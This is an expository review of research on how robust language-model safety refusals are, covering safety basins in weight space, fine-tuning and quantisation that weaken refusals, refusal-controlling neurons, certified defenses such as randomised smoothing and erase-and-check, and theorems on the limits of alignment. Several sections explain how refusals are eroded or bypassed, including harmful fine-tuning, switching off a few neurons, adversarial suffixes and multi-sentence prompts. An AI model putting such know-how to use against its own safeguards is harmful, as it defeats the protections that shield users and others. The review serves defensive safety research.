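These measures can rank the same changes differently. Suppose a layer is a 100 by 100 grid of weights, each either 1 or −1, and each column holds one neuron's output weights. The grid's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is then 100.

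| Change | Relative length | Rank | Neurons altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one neuron's weights to zero | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.05 or −0.05 at random to every weight | 0.05 | almost certainly 100 | 100 |
| Add 0.2 to every weight | 0.20 | 1 | 100 |

The random noise is the smallest change by length and the largest by rank. None of the three measures accounts for whether a change points towards the refusal boundary.

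### A flat region with a sharp edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea of a safety basin. They drew a random direction *d* in weight space and rescaled it in each layer *i* to match the length of that layer's weights *θ*:

*d̂*ᵢ = (*d*ᵢ / ‖*d*ᵢ‖) × ‖*θ*ᵢ‖

They then tested models with weights *θ* + *αd̂*, so *α* is the relative length of the change. At each step they sent the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. The four models had seven or eight billion parameters and came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families.

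In all four, the attack success rate barely changed for small *α* and then rose abruptly. Scores on knowledge tests changed more gradually. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

With only 80 requests, a small rise in the flat part could go undetected. Zero successes in 80 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

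The phrase-matching test also counts gibberish as a successful attack. In one random direction, Llama 2 wrote gibberish at *α* = 0.5 and −0.5. At −0.25 it answered a harmful request fluently and correctly added up a company's spending, while at 0.25 it refused the harmful request but got confused by the sum. The model generally stayed fluent until *α* went beyond about ±0.4, and a separate safety classifier gave a similar basin, so gibberish doesn't explain the basin's edge.

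Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*(*α*)), over the models with *S*(*α*) < *S*ₘₐₓ

Here *S*(*α*) is the attack success rate in percent, *S*ₘₐₓ is 100, and *α* is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. They average the score over three random directions because, in a test with eight directions, the average had nearly settled after three.

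As written, the formula measures a basin's depth much more than its width, because it leaves out models that always comply. If five sampled models have attack success rates of 0, 0, 10, 100 and 100, the score is the average of 100, 100 and 90 for the first three, or 96.7. A much wider basin, with rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, scores 98. Including every model would lower the first score to 58 and leave the second at 98. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a further measure.

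VISAGE distinguished between models with similar pass rates. The four unmodified models complied with 0.2% to 2.5% of 520 requests, but their VISAGE scores varied more widely. Llama 3 scored 90.4, Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Mistral scored 82.0. The paper gives two figures for Vicuna, 73.3 and 77.4. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. An older Mistral model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one.

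### Why random directions mislead

The √*d* rule for flat boundaries applies to weights as well as inputs. With seven billion weights, the boundary would typically be about 84,000 times as far away in a random direction as along the shortest path. Even if the basin is wide in random directions, its edge may therefore be very close in some other direction. This matters for fine-tuning because it does not move weights at random.

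Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path a model follows in training, so they plotted the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Brief training on harmful examples moved Llama 2 out of its basin, but adding an equal number of safe examples kept it inside.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how far models' weights could move in two directions. The alignment direction is a model's weights after safety training minus its weights before. The harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful data produces. The table shows the largest move that kept each model safe, on the paper's relative scale.

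| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. It can't extend indefinitely along the alignment direction, since moving the weights far enough backwards returns the model to its state before safety training. They also report that the two directions are nearly perpendicular, but so are almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions.

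The AsFT training method is designed to keep fine-tuning inside the narrow basin. It splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a perpendicular remainder, and penalizes the remainder in proportion to its squared length. If the alignment direction were (1, 0) and the update (3, 4), the remainder would be (0, 4) and its squared length 16.

The researchers fine-tuned four models to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to 43.1% of harmful requests on average, compared with 7.6% after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was about the same (88.3% and 87.8%). Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not make the model safer.

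Nearly all of weight space is perpendicular to any one direction, so AsFT's penalty also limits how far the weights move overall, which may explain some of its benefit. However, Lisa, an existing method that restricts overall movement, left an average unsafe rate of 19.7%, so the choice of direction probably helped too.

### What happens to the basin in ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless training data can also shrink a safety basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples either at random or by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes on the weights. They then computed VISAGE over 100 random directions.

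| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5, 2.1% | 67.7, 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5, 5.8% | 59.3, 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0, 12.7% | 52.8, 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8, 18.4% | 48.9, 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients mostly came from tasks with very short expected answers, such as classification, which conflict with the models' tendency to write at length. Leaving out these examples preserved more of the basin without extra safety data.

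Within each model, a lower VISAGE score went with a higher attack success rate. But Qwen started with the higher score of the two models and ended with the higher attack success rate under all three selections. This is evidence against Peng and colleagues' suggestion that a model with a higher score will be safer after fine-tuning, which they supported mainly by comparing Llama 2 and Vicuna. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of *α* for each model, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

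*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, suggests that fine-tuning leaves some of the safety landscape intact. The researchers moved a Llama 3 model's weights along directions computed from gradients and mapped how well the model predicted harmful text. The pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46% between the original and fine-tuned models, compared with 20.37% for general text. This comparison uses a correlation, which ignores changes in the landscape's overall height, so a model could stop refusing while its landscape kept the same shape. Still, a repair method based on this finding reduced harmful answers from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best competing method.

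### The curvature bound

The curvature of the loss gives a rough estimate of how far the weights can move in the worst direction. Let *L* be a safety loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less inclined to give safe answers, and let *τ* be the highest acceptable value. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, start from the standard approximation for a small weight change *Δ*:

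*L*(*θ* + *Δ*) ≈ *L*(*θ*) + *g*·*Δ* + ½ *Δ*ᵀ*HΔ*

Here *g* is the gradient and *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes in each direction. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. At a stationary point, such as the bottom of a valley, the gradient is zero and the middle term disappears.
2. The last term is at most ½ *λ*ₘₐₓ‖*Δ*‖², where *λ*ₘₐₓ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.
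3. The loss therefore stays at or below *τ* as long as ½ *λ*ₘₐₓ‖*Δ*‖² is no more than *τ* − *L*(*θ*).

Rearranging gives the radius:

‖*Δ*‖ ≤ √(2(*τ* − *L*) / *λ*ₘₐₓ)

If *τ* − *L* is 0.5, the radius is 0.1 when *λ*ₘₐₓ is 100 and 0.5 when *λ*ₘₐₓ is 4. Because of the square root, cutting the curvature 25-fold increases the radius only fivefold.

The same formula shows how a basin can be wide in most directions but narrow in one. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and its loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 100. Before the loss reaches *τ*, the weights can move only 0.1 units in that direction but typically about 10 units in a random one, which is √*d* = 100 times as far.

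Both assumptions behind the bound are doubtful in practice. A model that has just learned a new task is unlikely to be at a stationary point of its safety loss. If the gradient has length 1 and points along the sharpest direction, the radius for *λ*ₘₐₓ = 4 falls from 0.5 to 0.31.

The second-order approximation may also become inaccurate before the weights move far enough for refusal to fail. If the loss is flat near the original weights and steep farther out, the curvature at the original weights will make the radius look too large. Stable regions cause the same problem for straight-line estimates in activation space. A sudden rise in attack success doesn't prove that the loss jumps, because under greedy decoding a model can switch answers after a tiny change in logits.

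The threshold *τ* is also approximate. *L* is a training loss rather than a refusal rate, so no value of *τ* corresponds exactly to the refusal boundary. Yang, Tao and colleagues describe a larger radius as a stronger safety guarantee, but these approximations make the radius only an estimate.

### Training for a flatter loss

Yang, Tao and colleagues' training method, ShaPO, aims to reduce the curvature. Each flattening update has two parts:

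1. **Find a bad neighbour.** Compute the gradient and move a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, changing only the neurons most closely linked to safety.
2. **Update from there.** Compute the gradient at this worse point, and use it to update the original weights.

A move of 0.1 from the bottom of a valley raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.02 if the curvature is 4. The method therefore favours the flatter valley, even if its lowest point is slightly higher.

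The researchers choose the neurons by training a linear probe to separate activations for safe and unsafe answers, then selecting the 1% of neurons whose output weights align best with the probe. When neurons were ranked this way in a preliminary test, fewer than 0.5% of them accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

ShaPO flattened the loss. For Llama-3-8B, the largest curvature was 25.2 before safety training, 15.0 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO that is less affected by unreliable training labels. If nothing else in the bound changed, reducing the curvature from 9.5 to 6.2 would extend the radius by about 23%.

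The effect on behaviour was modest. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, the average attack success rate was about 23% after DPO, 2.1% after Dr.DPO and 1.4% after ShaPO, so Dr.DPO, an existing method, had already achieved most of the improvement. In a more direct test, the researchers added flattening to plain DPO. Attack success fell from 28.8% to 26.3% as scored by one judge model and from 16.9% to 14.1% as scored by another. Flattening all the neurons worked slightly less well, and flattening a random selection had almost no effect. These benchmarks vary the prompts, not the weights, so the results are only indirect evidence that the basin grew.

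### Noise, quantisation and zeroth-order training

Reports that generic disturbances weaken safety seem to conflict with findings that safety survives large random changes to the weights. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding random noise to its weights or activations and by quantising it, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If the weights in a block run from −0.3 to 0.3, these values are 0.04 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.02. For weights with a typical size of 0.1, the rounding error has a relative length of about 0.12.

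The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| Weak weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% |
| Strong weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% |

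Differences in the models and requests tested help reconcile these results with a wide basin. The unmodified model already complied with about one HarmBench request in ten, whereas the Llama 3 model that Peng and colleagues tested complied with 0.4% of AdvBench requests. HarmBench probably contains more requests close to the refusal boundary, and a small weight change can flip those without affecting clear-cut refusals. Small changes can also turn compliance near the boundary into refusal. When Peng and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts, some slightly altered models refused more of them than the original did, although the Llama 2 test had only six prompts.

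The two studies also scaled their noise differently. Liu and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight. Noise of 0.001 is 5% of a typical weight of 0.02 but 20% of a typical weight of 0.005, so some layers may have changed far more than others. Liu and colleagues' noise levels therefore can't be converted directly to the *α* scale.

General damage to the model explains part of the effect of noise, since strong noise multiplied perplexity by two and a half. It explains the effect of quantisation less convincingly. Storing the weights in four bits raised perplexity by only 9% but nearly doubled attack success, while weak noise raised perplexity by 26% and attack success by only four percentage points. Rounding errors depend on the weights themselves, so quantisation may move the model in a direction that affects refusal more than a random one does. This explanation is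 tentative because the figures come from one model.

Liu and colleagues try to make safety more robust with zeroth-order training, which estimates a gradient by testing the loss on both sides of the current weights. For a random direction *v* and a small distance *β*, the estimate is

[(*f*(*θ* + *βv*) − *f*(*θ* − *βv*)) / 2*β*] × *v*

where *f* is the loss. On average, this method lowers the loss over a neighbourhood of the weights and not just at one point. It has an effect at a stationary point only if the curvature varies from place to place. In a perfectly quadratic valley, averaging raises the loss by the same amount everywhere, which gives the weights no reason to move. Random directions also test typical sensitivity, while ShaPO looks for the worst direction.

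Zeroth-order training is slow, so the researchers use it only as a finishing stage. They start with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then measure how much the safety loss rises when each layer is quantised or has noise added, and apply a short round of zeroth-order updates to the most sensitive layers.

| Condition | Original | After ordinary training | After zeroth-order training |
|---|---|---|---|
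| No disturbance | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement in HarmBench attack success. The finishing stage added small gains, but not on every measure. Under strong weight noise, for example, the share of answers without standard refusal openings rose slightly, from 14.7% to 15.6%. Extra training time doesn't seem to explain the gains, because in another experiment ten zeroth-order steps worked better than ten more ordinary ones. The finishing stage adds only about 13% to the training time and uses a third of the peak memory.

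### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Sparse changes test whether refusal depends on a few parts of the model. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons that influence refusal in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They measured the first-token logit gap, averaged over small sets of refusing and complying tokens. They ran the model on a harmful prompt and on a slightly altered version of it, then scored every neuron:

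importance = coupling × response

The coupling is how much the neuron changes the logit gap for each unit of its activation, and can be calculated from the weights. The response is how much the neuron's activation changes between the two prompts. A neuron with a coupling of 0.5 and a response of −4 scores −2, because it lowers the gap by 2. A neuron scores zero if either its coupling or its response is zero.

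The score is only a hypothesis about what a neuron does, so Liu, Li and Wu tested the 50 highest-ranked neurons in three ways:

- **Removal.** Switching them off reduced the logit gap by 64%. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%.
- **Transfer.** Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.
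- **Restoration.** Returning them to their original values on the altered prompts brought back 107.7% of the original gap.

Liu, Li and Wu conclude that these 50 neurons, 0.014% of the model's 350,208, control a refusal template and not whether the model refuses. Switching them off changed the form of the answer for about 80% of 520 harmful requests. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three answers complied, and all three included disclaimers.

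The result depends heavily on how answers are scored. In a smaller test, the same paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as flipping to compliance when the 50 neurons are off. That test used answers of at most 60 tokens, and may have counted a warning without a stock refusal as compliance. An evaluator who looked only at the logit gap or the opening words would greatly overestimate how often this change flips a refusal.

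The result also varies between models. Switching off the top 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B, whose refusals seem to depend on other parts of the network.

Other papers, including *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026), report that suppressing very few neurons can stop some models from refusing. This is compatible with the Qwen3-4B result if some neurons determine the words of a refusal and others carry the signal that one is needed. A ranking based on the first token will tend to find the neurons that determine the words.

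Safety training may not have altered the important neurons. When Liu, Li and Wu compared a Qwen2.5 model before and after instruction and safety training, every weight change above their threshold was in the attention layers, not in the neurons they had identified. They suggest that the training redirected signals through existing neurons. Refusal could then depend on a few neurons even though the alignment direction, the overall change from safety training, lies mostly elsewhere in the weights.

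The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on the logit gap. If every neuron's output weights were equally long, switching off any 50 neurons would change the model's output weights by about 1.2% of their length. Yet switching off the 50 chosen neurons reduced the logit gap by 64%, while switching off 50 random ones barely affected it.

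## Mathematical bounds on how small a flipping change can be

Every search described so far gives only an upper bound on the margin. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can flip the output. The margin lies between the two bounds, and we know it exactly only if the bounds are equal.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that when a defence randomises its inputs, a failed search is especially weak evidence that no small change exists, because the randomness can prevent the search from finding one.

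### Certificates from a limit on the slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a classifier's winning label leads by 2 logits (papers often call this lead the decision margin) and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4. A change of size *s* can then reduce the lead by at most 4*s*, so no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can flip the label.

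This certificate can be exact for a straight boundary. The earlier two-input classifier had *f* = 20 and a slope of 5 everywhere, so the certified distance is 20/5 = 4, which is the true margin. For a curved function, the certificate has to use the steepest slope anywhere in the region, not just the slope at the starting point. In the S-shaped example from the discussion of stable regions, the logit gap starts at 0.995 and the steepest slope is 6, so the certified distance is 0.995/6, or about 0.17. The boundary is at 0.5, so the certificate is correct but too cautious. The curvature radius for weight changes does not guarantee that no smaller change can flip the decision.

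Finding a good Lipschitz constant for a deep network is hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the product can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two constants is 9. The certified distance would then be a ninth of what the true constant would give.

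### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It builds a new classifier, the smoothed model, out of an existing one. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in the input, records the existing classifier's label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two possible labels, no change with an L2 length below

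*σ* × *Φ*⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed model's answer, where *Φ*⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. Chen and colleagues derive it by finding, among all classifiers that give 99% of the noisy copies the winning label, the one that loses its majority under the smallest change. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For 99% of the noise to fall on one side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, or 1.16 units. Moving the input 1.16 units puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. For any other classifier with the same *p*, it takes a change at least that large to tie the vote.

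The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original classifier. The 1% of noisy copies with the other label could all lie in a small region right beside the input. A tiny change could then move the input into that region and flip the original classifier, while the smoothed vote would hardly change. A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the smoothed model, which runs the classifier many times per input.

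The guaranteed radius is also small compared with the noise. In 10,000 dimensions, noise with *σ* = 0.5 has a typical length of 50, but passing under that noise 99% of the time guarantees a radius of only 1.16. This is the same gap between random and chosen directions that made a random-noise test misleading.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators use a lower confidence limit from a finite sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.9954 with 99% confidence, and the radius is about 1.30. If a million copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 2.2.

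### Proofs about edited text

A slope limit can be adapted to characters and words, whereas Gaussian noise doesn't make sense for them. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate how much a text classifier's lead can change per character edit. If the lead is 2 and each edit can reduce it by at most 0.8, the certificate covers two edits, since 2/0.8 = 2.5. The edits can be any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, at any positions.

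Ordinary edit distance has no meaning for the lists of numbers that a network's layers output, so the researchers use a related distance for sequences of vectors. Deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. This gives each layer its own constant, and the researchers multiply these to get an overall constant. They keep the overall constant small during training because otherwise the certified distances would be too small to be useful.

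One earlier technique encloses the possible embeddings at each position in a box. If any position can hold any character, the boxes contain every text of that length, and the proof fails. Another earlier method avoids this but can need tens of thousands of runs per text and doesn't handle insertions or deletions. The new method, LipsLev, needs a single run and is between ten thousand and ten million times faster.

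Abad Rocamora and colleagues used LipsLev to prove that 38.80% of the test articles in AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, would keep their correct label after any one-character edit. For two edits, the share was 13.93%. Some of the remaining articles may also keep their labels, because the slope limit may be loose. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring characters through a sliding window. The researchers hope to extend the method to more complex models, but they have no certificate for a chat model.

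### The assumptions behind SmoothLLM and erase-and-check

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a randomised defence for chat models that applies the voting idea to characters. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

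SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an adversarial string added to a request is "*k*-unstable", meaning it stops working whenever at least *k* of its characters change. The guarantee then depends on how likely random changes are to hit at least *k* of those characters. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random in each copy. About 98% of copies will have at least six changes in the string. If six changes always disable it, a majority vote over a few copies is almost certain to be safe.

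Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate declined smoothly as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 was

success rate = 0.292 × *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

which gives about 4% at six changes and never goes below 1.3%. They replace the strict assumption with a looser one, in which a string with at least *k* changes still works with probability at most *ε*. With *k* = 6 and *ε* = 0.05, each copy in the example is safe with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Ten copies are then more than enough for a 95% guarantee.

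The looser certificate is more realistic, but *ε* comes from measurements on known attacks. A string designed to survive character changes could have a much higher *ε*, and an ordinary rewording has no fragile string to disrupt. The certificate also describes how easily random changes break an existing attack, and does not give a margin, which is the distance from an ordinary prompt to the refusal boundary.

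Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a set limit, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt. With a limit of 20, if someone adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is certain to reject the longer prompt if the filter recognises the original as harmful.

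The proof assumes nothing about how fragile the added text is, but it requires that the filter recognise the original request and that the additions come at the end. Checking for tokens inserted anywhere takes far more runs. False alarms also accumulate across checks. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

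A guarantee against added text can also cover too much because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a short addition may change what a request means. If someone adds a sentence asking only for an explanation of why the request is dangerous, refusing may no longer be right.

### How many changed tokens a refusal certificate covers

More recent certificates hide or replace whole tokens at random. Suppose a system hides some of a prompt's tokens in each copy and someone then changes a few tokens of the prompt. Copies in which all the changed tokens are hidden look the same as before, so the change can affect only the other copies. If the original prompt gets a refusal in a share *p* of copies, and a share *s* of copies hide every changed token, the edited prompt gets a refusal in at least

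*p* − (1 − *s*)

of the copies.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this kind of vote to decide whether Llama 3 refuses or complies. For a majority vote to be safe, the expression above must exceed one half. With *p* = 0.99, the copies must hide all the changed tokens more than 51% of the time. In a 20-token prompt, each copy can therefore show at most nine tokens to certify one changed token, five to certify two, and three to certify three. A model is unlikely to judge a 20-token request correctly 99% of the time from only three tokens, so the researchers fine-tune it on partly hidden prompts. If nothing is hidden, *s* is zero and there is no certificate.

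The condition printed in Cheng and colleagues' paper is too lenient. It requires the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 1 − 2*s*, but the gap must exceed 2 − 2*s* for the proof to hold. Suppose each copy shows 10 of 20 tokens and 90% of copies lead to a refusal. A single changed token appears in half of the copies, and if all of those flip, refusals can fall to 40%, yet the printed condition would still certify the prompt. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, a result that doesn't depend on the proof.

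Chen and colleagues certified safety detectors, which are chat models instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ran a million random copies in which each token had a 10% chance of being hidden or replaced. The table shows the average number of changes that provably could not stop the smoothed detector from flagging a request.

| What the changes are counted in | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit set by meaning |
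|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, with random hiding | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Tokens, with random replacement | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Characters, with random replacement | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

Even these small distances depend on a very low detection threshold: the smoothed detector flags a request if more than about one in 22,000 random copies looks harmful. The threshold must be this low because a copy hides all *d* changed tokens with probability only 0.1*ᵈ*. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the guarantee covers only 10% of copies after one change, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. Four tokens is therefore the most that hiding can certify at this setting. When the researchers raised the threshold to 10% or 50% of copies, the average certified distance fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but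 did not measure its false alarm rate on separate ones.

The last column of the table gives an estimated limit on the certified distance. The researchers estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove before each request stopped being harmful, and subtracted one. The limit is about two tokens, which is hardly above GPT-4o's certified distance. Beyond it, some edits produce a harmless request, which a good detector should not flag. This is the condition *q*(*x*′) = *q*(*x*) again, which a certificate based on counting tokens cannot include. For longer texts, the limit explains less of why the certified distances are small. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified distance for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.84 at its best.

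These figures are for detectors. The same mathematics could in principle be used to certify a chat model's own answers, but Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates for these to remain difficult to obtain.

Guarantees get weaker as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability that every turn is safe falls to about 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decline by assuming that a conversation usually stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. They say this improves the guarantee when the probability of doing both exceeds the worst-case probability of staying safe. By their own definitions this can't happen, because staying safe and keeping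 that distance is never more likely than staying safe.

Their guarantee covers only small edits to each message (five characters in the main tests), and they estimate its parameters by sampling. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the chat models in these certification studies date from 2024 or earlier. None of the certificates covers an ordinary rewording of a whole sentence.

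### Behaviour expectation bounds

A theorem can also give an upper bound for a whole class of models, by proving that a prompt with a certain effect must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, do this for unwanted behaviour in general. They assume that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and they write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

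*P* = *α* × *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is an ill-behaved part, *P*₊ is a well-behaved part, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model reads a prompt.

A prompt changes these weights the way evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. For example, a toy model might write either formally or in slang, with the slang part starting at a weight of one in a million. If each slang sentence in the prompt is *e*³ (about 20) times as likely under the slang part as under the formal part, the slang part's weight rises to 14% after four such sentences, 77% after five and 98.5% after six.

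The theorem guarantees that some prompt of at most

(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences brings the average score to within *ε* of the ill-behaved part's level. The logarithms are natural, and *β* measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two parts, which is 3 in the toy model. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives 5.8, so six sentences are enough. Making slang a thousand times rarer adds only 2.3 sentences. Training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore gives limited protection, if the theorem's assumptions hold.

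The mixture itself is a mild assumption, since any distribution can be split in this way. Two other conditions carry the result:

- **The parts stay distinguishable.** Each new sentence from the ill-behaved part must favour it by at least *β* on average, however much text came before. If the well-behaved part adapted to the prompt and began to write similarly, the evidence would stop accumulating.
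- **The ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved.** Its average score must remain bad after every possible prompt. A tendency to comply that disappeared when the context became suspicious would not qualify.

The theorem applies to a behaviour only if some part of the model meets both conditions. Language models give every token a probability above zero, but this does not guarantee that such a part exists.

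Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They did not test refusals, but for two personality and opinion traits in the Llama family, they estimated log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20. The ratio of these values, which roughly predicts the prompt length at which the behaviour should change, is about one to six sentences. In one experiment with Llama 2, the fitted ratio was three sentences, and the behaviour changed at about that length.

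The paper extends the theorem in several ways. If the developer puts a protective instruction before the conversation, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates *n* answers and keeps the best, the guaranteed length grows by log(*n*)/*β*, or about 1.5 sentences for 100 answers in the toy model. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text. An appendix relaxes the first condition by letting the difference between the parts shrink as the text gets longer, which can change how the guaranteed length depends on *α*.

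The researchers also conjecture that safety training might reduce *α* but increase *β*, which would have opposite effects on the guaranteed length. Their estimate of *β* was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the model before that training.

As with reachable sets, the theorem concerns what some prompt can make a model do, not how close a given request is to the refusal boundary. The prompt can be any text and need not keep the original request. The theorem is therefore compatible with the certificates above, because a detector can provably withstand two changed tokens and still fail when someone adds six sentences. The theorem also covers only the model, and many products put a filter in front of it.

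### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on one type of filter, which rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Let *f*(*x*) be a continuous score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, with a threshold *τ*, and let *D*(*x*) be the rewritten prompt. The filter cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
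- **Utility preservation.** If *f*(*x*) is below *τ*, the filter leaves the prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness.** After rewriting, every prompt scores below *τ*.

The theorem requires that the space of prompts be connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces, and that some prompts score below the threshold and some above. A one-dimensional case shows why the theorem holds. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let *f*(*x*) = *x*, and let *τ* = 0.5. The filter must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so a continuous filter must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 doesn't score below 0.5, so the filter is not complete.

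Dropping any one property removes the conflict. A filter that sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and preserves utility, but it is not continuous at 0.5. A filter that sends every prompt to 0.2 is continuous and complete, but it does not preserve utility.

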